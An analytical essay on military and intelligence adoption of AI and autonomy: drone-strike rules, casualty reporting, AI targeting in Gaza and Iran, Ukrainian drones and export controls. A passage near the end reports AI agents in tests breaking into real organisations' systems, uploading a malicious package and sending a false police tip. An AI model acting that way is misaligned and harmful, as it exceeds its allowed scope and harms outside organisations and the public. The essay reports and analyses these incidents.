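The researchers chose July 2011 partly from the interviews and partly by searching the casualty data for the point where the trend broke. This is also a problem, because testing for a drop at a date chosen partly because deaths dropped there makes the result look stronger than it is. They had no comparison country either, because the data for Afghanistan were too poor. The paper is also careless in places. Its text mentions 351 strikes, while its table adds up to 430.

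Other changes at the time may also have reduced civilian deaths. War on the Rocks points to better drones, more analysts and improved intelligence, which would have reduced mistakes under any rule. Relations with Pakistan had also collapsed by mid-2011, after the Datta Khel strike and the raid that killed bin Laden, so the CIA had diplomatic reasons to be careful. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology alone would not have protected civilians while the rules still allowed their deaths. Their argument is reasonable, and the rule probably did save lives, but the figure of 320 is a rough guess.

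The study found no sudden change in the number of strikes, although they became less frequent over time. Shavell's model predicts a similar pattern under a negligence rule, which makes people more careful but does little to limit how often they act. On this evidence, tighter rules and public criticism had a clearer effect on how carefully the CIA used armed drones than on its willingness to use them.

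In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko, Raman and Kreps argue that the United States could protect civilians in this way without weakening security. They found only that the number of militants killed did not suddenly fall, and they did not measure later attacks by militants. Their paper also describes an award for "courageous restraint" that General Stanley McChrystal introduced in Afghanistan, which saved civilians but led to more American casualties and soon failed. Restraint put fewer Americans at risk in Pakistan because there were few American troops on the ground for the drones to protect.

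### Public reporting and its repeal

In July 2016 Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish a yearly count of strikes and deaths outside areas of active hostilities. The order covered the CIA as well as the military. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported 53 strikes for that year. The Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline, according to Fortune (2019), and Trump revoked the requirement in March 2019.

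Trump's order (Federal Register, 2019) noted that Congress already required a similar report from the Pentagon. That law remains in force, and the defence secretary must publish the report unless doing so would threaten national security. But the law does not cover the CIA, so the repeal ended public reporting for the agency that was already harder to observe. The Washington Times (2019) made the same point.

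Nobody outside the government can tell whether the CIA became less careful after 2019, because the repeal ended the official figures that might have shown it. In Yemen, it is uncertain whether a campaign even exists. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) notes that the United States has not confirmed a strike on al-Qaeda there since 2020, although local media reported several in 2025 and early 2026. The Yemen Data Project attributed eight drone strikes to the United States in the last year of Biden's presidency, according to *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention*, an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com. The CIA and the White House refused to comment after one earlier strike, and New America's *Is the United States Waging a Secret Drone War in Yemen Again?* points out that the military's published data would not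 include covert CIA strikes.

The rules on who may approve a strike have changed just as easily. Trump replaced Obama's guidance in 2017, and Biden later restored something close to it. In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets and reduced White House control. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could damage terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

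The Pentagon attributed 153 civilian deaths to its operations in 2025, up from two in 2024, Singh and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* attributes all 153 to three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025, one of which hit a migrant detention centre. The increase is weak evidence about the effect of the new directive, however. The strikes were part of a seven-week bombing campaign against the Houthi movement, which was firing on ships in the Red Sea, and the Pentagon classed Yemen as a theatre of active armed conflict. So much more bombing would probably have killed more civilians under the old rules too.

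Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, published a count of 208 civilians killed in the same campaign, based partly on site visits by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights. The Pentagon's investigators did not visit the sites of the three incidents it confirmed, and 15 other incidents were still under review in February 2026. Even so, the independent figure is only about a third higher than the official one, a much smaller gap than in 2016. One reason may be that the Pentagon has to list the date and place of each confirmed incident, so that others can challenge it.

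The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths still depends on whom it classes as a civilian. It found no civilian deaths from its 2025 operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, where it had begun attacking boats that it said belonged to "narco-terrorists". Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military intervention, objected to the omission of deaths on those boats. The Pentagon excludes people it considers to have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, so it counts a death on one of the boats only if it accepts that the victim was a civilian.

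### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. The crew and analysts believed the driver was preparing another attack. They watched men load what they thought were explosives, and fired a missile when the car reached a courtyard. The military said it had stopped an imminent attack and that a second explosion proved there had been a bomb in the car. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike".

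The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Reporters from *The New York Times* interviewed his colleagues and family and obtained security camera footage from the office, which showed him filling containers with water to take home. The newspaper published its findings on September 10, and a week later the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Central Command had already been looking into reports of civilian deaths, so it might have found the error itself, but senior officers defended the strike in public until reporters disproved their account.

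An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Raman and colleagues note that this was also the outcome of most earlier mistakes. Publicity did have some effect. In 2023, after this and other *Times* investigations, the Pentagon introduced standard procedures for investigating civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) accuses the current administration of dismantling such protections.

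The reporters had advantages they would not have had in Pakistan's tribal areas. The military had announced the strike, so the reporters knew whom to question. They could reach the house, and the victim's employer had cameras. If a covert strike had hit the same car in a remote valley, the victim might have been recorded as a bomber.

### What carries over to AI

Because people flew these drones, the programme cannot show how an agency behaves when it lets a machine decide when to fire. It is more relevant to software that helps people make such decisions. In signature strikes, officials already identified targets by a set of observable features, much as recognition software does. They also used computer models to estimate how many bystanders a strike would kill, and compared the estimate with a limit that policymakers could raise or lower.

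In software, such a limit could be a setting. That could make restraint more reliable, because a program would apply the limit to every target and record each exception. But it would also let one official relax the limit for thousands of targets at once, without having to persuade any of the analysts, lawyers and drone crews who used to apply it.

The "near certainty" process also depended on a slow pace. At roughly one strike every five days, seven officials could each examine the evidence and object. They could not have done this for the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. An agency working at that speed could check only a sample of its targets, and the drone programme gives little reason to trust measurements that an agency keeps private.

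Software trained on the strike records could repeat their mistakes. If the CIA labelled unidentified dead men as militants, the software would label similar men as militants too, and it would score well when engineers tested it against the same records. Finding the error would require outside evidence, such as the reporters in Kabul collected.

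## Who has deployed autonomous AI first

Software now helps the Israeli and American armed forces choose targets on a much larger scale than the drone programme did. Nearly all of it is decision support, with a person approving each attack. Officials also announce many systems that nobody has used yet, so identifying who was first requires separating announcements from routine use.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

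Israel's army has used at least two AI systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel suggests buildings and other structures, and Lavender suggests people. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, up from 50 a year before. The army has not explained what information Gospel uses. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) cites experts who think it draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and patterns of behaviour. Without reliable records of those inputs, commanders cannot work out why a mistaken strike happened.

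Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for an article in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers checked a sample, found about 10% of the names were wrong, and used the list anyway. If the sample was representative, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

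The army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Sullivan points out that nobody outside the army can tell how well either system performs.

Both systems are decision support, since officers decided whether to attack. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name contributes very little judgment, so calling them decision support can obscure how much of the decision the software has taken over.

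Israel's use of Gospel, an AI system that recommends targets, against Hamas in 2021 counts against the theory that rivalry drives adoption. That theory predicts that militaries will use AI first against capable enemies, but Hamas had no air force and little ability to jam Israeli equipment. The case fits the theory that militaries adopt risky AI early when the harm falls on people who cannot hold them accountable, since Gaza's civilians could not vote in Israel and had little hope of winning damages. Israel also had other reasons to adopt Gospel, including a strong software industry and an air force that had run out of targets in earlier wars.

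The American counterpart is Maven, which the Pentagon began developing in 2017. Palantir now supplies the main version, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that image recognition let the military process 1,000 targets a day instead of fewer than 100, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised the number to 5,000.

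The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was Maven's largest test. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that they had been hitting more than 1,000 a day, while the Army's artillery school teaches that one coordination cell can handle 13 or 14 (AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*). This comparison overstates the software's contribution, because the average was about 340 targets a day and a whole air campaign is not comparable to a single artillery cell. Planners had also probably chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war.

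If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, it could handle nearly 15 times as many as the military struck. But more targets did not bring victory. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the head of Central Command reportedly warned Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and that Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. An army that makes this mistake will overestimate a targeting system's value and adopt it too early, even if the army counts every civilian death.

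War increased demand for Maven, which had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The military's immunity from lawsuits hardly changed in those months, so it cannot explain the increase. A January order to adopt AI faster may explain part of it.

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Steckler puts it above 175. According to media reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so the public could not tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, failed to flag it or had no part in the error.

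Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the main danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said that armed forces "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features" in AI tools, so they do not get them. We would expect this from an army that does not fear lawsuits, based on Galasso and Luo's work on medical devices. One expert's remark is weak evidence, but it fits the care claim better than the timing claim.

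The US military used Claude extensively. American forces reportedly used it in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though its role there is unclear. They also used it in the opening strikes on Iran, less than a day after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk. Replacing it took months, and by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, told reporters (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on one supplier had been a mistake. The known uses were all analysis and decision support, and none is known to have involved Claude firing a weapon.

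### Office chatbots and intelligence reports

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025, three years after the public got ChatGPT. It first offered Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026. By September, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel had tried it and about 500,000 used it almost daily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. The 1.7 million total conflicts with another official's claim, made the same week, that the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

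The Pentagon also says its staff have created 100,000 AI agents on the platform. That number doesn't show what the agents do or whether anyone still uses them. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil did not allow them to build agents or connect the system to their inbox. The official paid for Claude at home, and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government computers. Other staff may have better access, but for this official the civilian market was well ahead of the military.

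It is hard to say whether the Pentagon is ahead of ordinary employers in using AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, compares the Pentagon's June figure of 43% of staff with a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5% of American companies used AI, as did 36.1% of those with more than 250 employees. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of staff who have tried a tool and the others are shares of companies that use one. In any case, chatbots that draft reports to Congress carry little risk for anyone outside the Pentagon.

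Intelligence agencies disclose much less. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026)). No human was involved, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency has not said what the report was about or whether it was accurate. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analysis software within two years, and teams of agents later. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, but that figure doesn't show how many it deployed. The agency's covert hacking centre also plans to use more AI.

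John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has said that the agency cannot "wait for a risk-free approach" to new technology (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). His statement is evidence of the agency's attitude toward risk, but the AI tools it has admitted to using would be ordinary in a bank or a newspaper. In 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency was still building its own chatbot, ChatDIA.

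The more ambitious announcements describe future systems. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) presents this capability as a goal. When Biddle revealed the hacking programme ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army was still hoping to buy it.

### Drones that still need pilots

Russian jamming gives Ukraine more reason than anyone to want autonomous weapons. Yet Steckler found that every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more.

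The most common form of autonomy is terminal guidance. A pilot selects a target, and if the link then fails, the drone finishes the attack on its own. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, like most guided missiles. Such guidance is now cheaper and more widely used. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes are still not very precise.

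Fuller autonomy is difficult on a small, cheap drone. It cannot carry the computers that the best models need, and the models that fit are roughly 30% worse at detecting objects. The drone must also tell a burnt-out tank from a working one and a soldier from a farmer, while the enemy puts out inflatable decoys. Many units have instead responded to jamming with a better way of keeping people in control, a fibre-optic cable between drone and pilot that nobody can jam.

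Drone swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, are less advanced than their publicity suggests. They still need at least one pilot, and in January 2026 The Fourth Law's own chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated". In a much-cited 2021 report, a United Nations panel described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could be set to attack without a data link, but the panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode.

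### Eight barriers inside the American military

Steckler's paper is the strongest evidence that armed forces do not adopt autonomy easily. He draws on his own service and on interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, and sorts the obstacles to adoption into eight groups.

| Barrier | An example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the best models |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, until 2025, though some units left it behind when they went to war |
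| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
| Politics | Google let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018 |
| Industry | American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing | The Navy ordered a robotic helicopter, the Fire Scout, in 2012 and cleared it for operations in 2019 |
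| Integration | Units received Replicator drones with no new guidance on how to fight with them |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

None of the eight obstacles Steckler describes is fear of lawsuits. Immunity may still matter, because the American military already has it, and an army that had to pay damages might face a ninth obstacle. But the list does show that protection from accountability is far from enough to produce fast adoption.

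Other kinds of accountability do appear in the record of early deployments. Google's employees could protest against Project Maven only because they had found out about it. The waiting times in Iraq and Afghanistan varied even though American forces had much the same legal immunity in both wars, so rules of engagement can slow an army that no court will punish.

One Navy officer told Steckler that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi movement, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about relying on it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of training and doctrine, but the captain also had a strong personal reason for caution, since a failure could have sunk the ship. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, both the accountable and the protected agency waited four years when a failure threatened their own people. One officer's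 account illustrates this pattern but doesn't prove it.

In a different kind of failure, the Army kept the Shadow drone programme for a decade because it promoted people who reported success and gave junior officers few ways to complain. Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the drone. The Army was slow to hear about problems even when a failing system mostly harmed the Army itself, so it is likely to be slower still to hear about harm to outsiders.

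Other researchers see much faster adoption. Kreps argues that AI now moves from laboratory to combat in months, and describes four ways this happens. Leaders can sponsor a programme, as they did with Maven, whose algorithms went from training to live use in under a year. Units can try tools in exercises. Soldiers can start using commercial software without permission, as Ukrainians did with Telegram before their government banned it from official devices in 2024. Developers can update a system during the fighting, which is how Ukraine's battlefield map, Delta, gained new features within days.

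Kreps and Steckler disagree less than they seem to, because most of Kreps's quick successes are software that informs people, while Steckler mainly studies machines that have to move and act by themselves. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) described a Pentagon stuck in pilot projects, even though one of its command systems had a usable version in 18 months and was deployed globally six months later. They wrote four months before GenAI.mil opened, so part of their complaint is now out of date.

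Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity helps explain the difference. He argues that the spread of a military technology depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it well. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and change, which is why few navies have mastered them. A chatbot requires little of either, so 1.7 million people could try one within a year. A large force of autonomous drones would require new training, new supply lines and officers willing to give up the aircraft they built their careers on.

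The theory predicts that, of two armies with equal legal protection, the one that reorganises more easily will adopt faster, and that more money will not make up for a failure to reorganise. It does not include legal protection as a factor. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence but received only hundreds of drones from Replicator. Ukraine, with a tiny fraction of that budget, uses around 9,000 drones a day.

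### Companies that people can sue

Commercial firms have gone further with autonomy than any army is known to have outside missile defence. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020, although anyone its cars injure can sue and regulators can revoke its permits. The cars choose every turn and stop without approval, but they operate only on roads the company has validated, and Steckler notes that remote staff in the United States and the Philippines advise them in difficult situations. Armies also want driverless supply vehicles, but most ground robots in Ukraine are far from autonomous.

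Waymo's lead has more to do with driving conditions than with law. Its engineers can train the software on more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars will operate, and nobody there is trying to fool the sensors. But Waymo's lead shows that liability need not prevent early deployment if the technology works and people want it.

Software agents have spread faster. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through a customer's accounts. In December, the company opened them to anyone paying $20 a month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people had set up accounts with a rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Nobody approves each step these agents take. Companies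 can release them so freely partly because their mistakes are usually much less serious than a missile strike.

Accountability has not made all of these companies careful. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company was slow to tell regulators the full story. California suspended Cruise's permit about three weeks after the accident, and it could act that quickly because its regulators could demand the video. No outside body had that power over the Pentagon after the Minab strike.

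AI laboratories also had serious failures in 2026. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

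In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

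These incidents count against the claim that organizations are reckless only when the law protects them. The companies could be sued and knew their models better than anyone, yet competition still led them to run tests whose safeguards failed. The disclosures also let other developers check their own test environments for the same error, and let the public see that a simulation can be unsafe if its network settings are wrong.

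An intelligence agency that tests similar agents could easily make similar mistakes. Its classified networks have no internet connection, which should prevent some of these mistakes. But an agency that trains agents to break into foreign systems must connect them to outside networks at some point. If one of them entered the wrong company's network, the company might notice an intruder but could not easily learn whose it was. Congressional committees might hear about it, but the public probably would not.

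We can conclude little from an agency's clean public record if most incidents stay secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful agency has a 20% chance of an AI incident in a year and a careless one has an 80% chance. If every incident became public, a clean record for the year would be four times as likely at the careful agency. If only one incident in 20 became public, the careful agency would have a clean record 99% of the time and the careless one 96% of the time.

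### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia make a fairly good comparison because their armies fight on the same ground, against the same kind of jamming, but with different degrees of accountability. Ukraine has investigative journalists, a parliament and allies who can withhold weapons, although martial law has weakened some of these checks. Russian officials face much less scrutiny from courts, the press or voters. If a lack of accountability strongly encouraged autonomy, Russia should be clearly ahead in deploying it.

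Steckler's evidence does not show that Russia adopted AI autonomy before Ukraine. Both countries make millions of drones a year, most of which depend on a human pilot. Both have fitted some drones with processors from the American company Nvidia's Jetson line, which run AI on board, and Russia gets its supply through the grey market. Russia did gain an early advantage when Ukrainian commanders dismissed first-person-view drones, and later fibre-optic ones, as too primitive. But human pilots control both kinds, so the advantage was not in autonomy.

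The comparison has weaknesses. Sanctions make advanced chips harder for Russia to buy, which could offset any effect of weaker accountability. Each side copies what it captures from the other, so neither could keep a lead for long. Ukraine is also fighting for national survival, while Russia chose to invade. Ukraine's greater need may be pushing it to adopt autonomy as much as Russia's greater freedom from scrutiny pushes Russia.

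The effect of an existential threat is clearest in Ukraine's testing rules. Before 2022, approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average, but it can now take as little as two weeks. The head of Brave1, which lets foreign companies test weapons at the front, said that "there's no need to wait months for testing permits". Some American drones failed badly in Ukraine at first, and their makers improved them by working with units there.

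This is less careless than it looks, because the people who bear much of the risk can stop using a bad product. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That is a quick and effective form of accountability when drones fail to fly or to hit anything, but it works less well for harm to civilians, because soldiers may not notice a mistaken identification and have less reason to report it. People in Gaza had no comparable way to stop the use of Lavender.

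China's military is very well shielded from public scrutiny and has a large budget. The country also has an intense rivalry with the United States and a drone industry with more than 80% of the world market, but it has not fought a major war since 1979. Its forces are reportedly training to deceive enemy AI, which suggests that they take the technology seriously, but there is no public record of Chinese autonomous weapons being used in combat. The Chinese case is therefore little evidence about adoption, except that secrecy, money and industrial capacity are not enough to produce visible use without a war.

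### Which actors are ahead

The table leaves out older weapons such as the Phalanx. The ratings of protection and need are rough judgments.

| Actor | Protection from accountability | Need | Highest known autonomy in routine use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli army in Gaza | Strong towards Gazans, weaker at home | High, against a weaker enemy | Software proposes targets and officers approve them | 2021 |
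| US forces in the Iran war | Strong abroad | High | Software helps to find and rank targets and commanders approve them | 2026 at this scale |
| CIA | Very strong | Rivalry with other states | Undisclosed, apart from one report that AI wrote alone | 2026 |
| Ukrainian army | Moderate | National survival | Drones finish attacks on targets that pilots chose | By 2025 |
| Russian army | Strong | High | Apparently similar to Ukraine | By 2025 |
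| Chinese army | Very strong | Rivalry without war | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo | Weak | Commercial | Cars carry passengers without a driver, with remote advice | 2020 |
| AI companies | Fairly weak | Commercial | Agents write code, send email and spend money | 2025 to 2026 |

On this evidence, military and intelligence bodies shielded from accountability do not generally adopt risky AI autonomy first. The companies with the least protection from accountability have put the most autonomous systems of recent years into everyday use. Among armies, need explains adoption better than protection does, since Ukraine and Russia have ended up with similar drones despite their different governments. Neither budget nor type of government predicts the order of adoption well.

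Israel's early use of Gospel is the best evidence for a narrower claim, that protected bodies may adopt a tool early when it increases their power and its mistakes harm people who cannot complain. Accountable organisations such as hospitals and taxi companies do not choose people to kill, so Israel's timing cannot be compared with theirs. An equally threatened army that had to compensate civilians would be a better comparison, but no such army exists.

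Secrecy distorts the table in two directions. Agencies hide some of what they use, so the protected actors look less advanced than they are. This error is probably largest for hacking tools, because an enemy can take apart a captured drone but may never find a program that deletes itself. Officials also publicize what they want rivals and legislators to notice, such as 13,000 targets or 100,000 agents, which makes the same actors look more advanced. Companies exaggerate too, but millions of customers can check their claims by trying the products.

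The CIA or the National Security Agency could have used autonomous hacking agents for years without any public source reporting it. A large hidden lead across the whole American system is less likely, because Army Cyber Command was still looking for a supplier of such agents in October 2026. Stanley, who has access to many secret programmes, also said of the Pentagon's AI that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go", though he was asking for more money and staff and so had a reason to stress the gap.

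## Export controls on drones and AI

Export laws also influence who gets autonomous systems first, and they treat armed forces differently from other customers. This difference supports the claim that export controls concentrate dangerous technology in armies and intelligence agencies, because they restrict foreign buyers and exempt the state's own agencies. It also supports the opposing claim that the controls make foreign armies more accountable, because buyers of American weapons must accept conditions and inspections.

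### How a licence works

An American company may need a licence to export an item, depending on whether the government lists it as sensitive, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. The State Department licenses weapons, including armed drones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses "dual-use" goods, such as AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses. A company can sell an advanced AI chip to a Norwegian bank without a licence but needs one to sell it to a Chinese bank. It needs a licence to sell even an ordinary American laptop to a Chinese military intelligence agency, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.

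An army needs no export licence for equipment it uses at home. When American forces send dual-use goods abroad, they can usually rely on an exemption called License Exception GOV. Its text, eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lets any US agency ship goods for its own official use, and lets companies ship goods without a licence if the Pentagon asks them to in writing. The armed forces of cooperating governments, such as Britain and Japan, also qualify, but not for cybersecurity tools or the most sensitive items. GOV is one of the very few exemptions that the Bureau of Industry and Security allows for missile technology. *Export Authorizations Pertaining to the U.S. Government* describes a parallel exemption for weapons.

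These exemptions make sense for laws that mainly aim to keep technology away from adversaries. Such laws do little to make the technology safe. For example, an application to export recognition software does not have to state how often the software mistakes civilians for soldiers.

### Armed drones

The main international limit on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal understanding that dates from 1987 and has 35 mostly Western member states. It has no inspectors or penalties. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* explains that the founders included drones because they expected them to become another delivery vehicle. The strictest category covers missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 km and carry at least 500 kg. Members should normally refuse to export these, under what the Arms Control Association's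 *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* calls a "strong presumption of denial".

The American Reaper, Chinese Wing Loong II and Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones can all kill people with guided missiles. The Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg, far above the threshold. The Wing Loong II can carry about 480 kg, just below it, and the TB2 about 150 kg.

The MTCR threshold does not depend on autonomy. Israel's Harpy, which chooses its own radar targets, has a warhead of only about 30 kg. Israel sold Harpys to China in the 1990s, and when China sent some back for work a decade later, the United States objected and restricted defence cooperation with Israel. Israel passed a stricter export law in 2007. American pressure did more here than the MTCR to restrain trade in an autonomous weapon.

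The United States has repeatedly loosened its own interpretation of the MTCR. The regime's members change its guidelines only by consensus, and the United States had been proposing looser rules for drones since 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In 2020, the first Trump administration stopped waiting for agreement and began treating selected large drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as part of the less restricted category. The Biden administration adopted its own more flexible interpretation in 2025, according to Air Force Times' *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality*.

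On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review exports of advanced drones the same way it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones. The aim was largely commercial. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* wanted the United States to become the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

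### Whether American restraint slowed the spread

Other countries sold drones while the United States held back. The Cipher Brief credited Israel with 60% of the market and an estimated 165 exports between 2010 and 2014, though many of these drones were unarmed. China sold armed drones to governments that the United States had refused. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could buy only an unarmed version of the Predator from the United States, so it bought Wing Loongs from China. In January 2020 a missile from a Wing Loong killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, and a BBC investigation concluded that the Emirates was probably operating the drone.

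Turkey later took over much of China's market, according to *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group also lists Ethiopia and Sudan among the places where combatants have used Iranian drones.

*Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. It finds that threats such as terrorism did not fully explain which countries sought and obtained them. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to do so until 2010, after which autocracies became more likely. The paper attributes much of the change to supply, since China had entered the export market. This suggests that American restraint on exports changed the mix of owners. It kept American drones from many governments with little accountability at home, but those governments found another supplier.

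Drone Wars UK's later report, *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties*, found that more than 40 states operate large armed drones, and that 22 of them acquired their first after the start of 2021. It also found that 15 countries had used such drones to attack targets inside their own borders, more than had used them against other states. In theory, people attacked by their own government may be able to sue it or vote it out, but these options offer little protection in a civil war or a dictatorship.

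None of these counts shows how many more states would have bought armed drones if the United States had sold them freely. Before 2011, Israel was almost the only alternative supplier, and American refusals probably delayed some buyers. The refusals had much less effect once China and Turkey were selling. *Proliferated Drones*, an older assessment from the Center for a New American Security, likewise concluded that the United States could slow the spread but not stop it. Better evidence would come from comparing countries that Washington refused with similar countries it approved, but refusals often stay private.

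### AI chips and models

AI export controls began with hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

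The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. On November 19, 2026, it formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The repeal changed little in practice, because nobody had ever enforced the rule.

The November regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also added limits. Chinese companies could not freely import the best chips but could rent time on them abroad. The bureau had held since 2009 that selling remote computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a company based in China, or in another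 country under an American arms embargo, with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips supply. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies operating there are mostly exempt.

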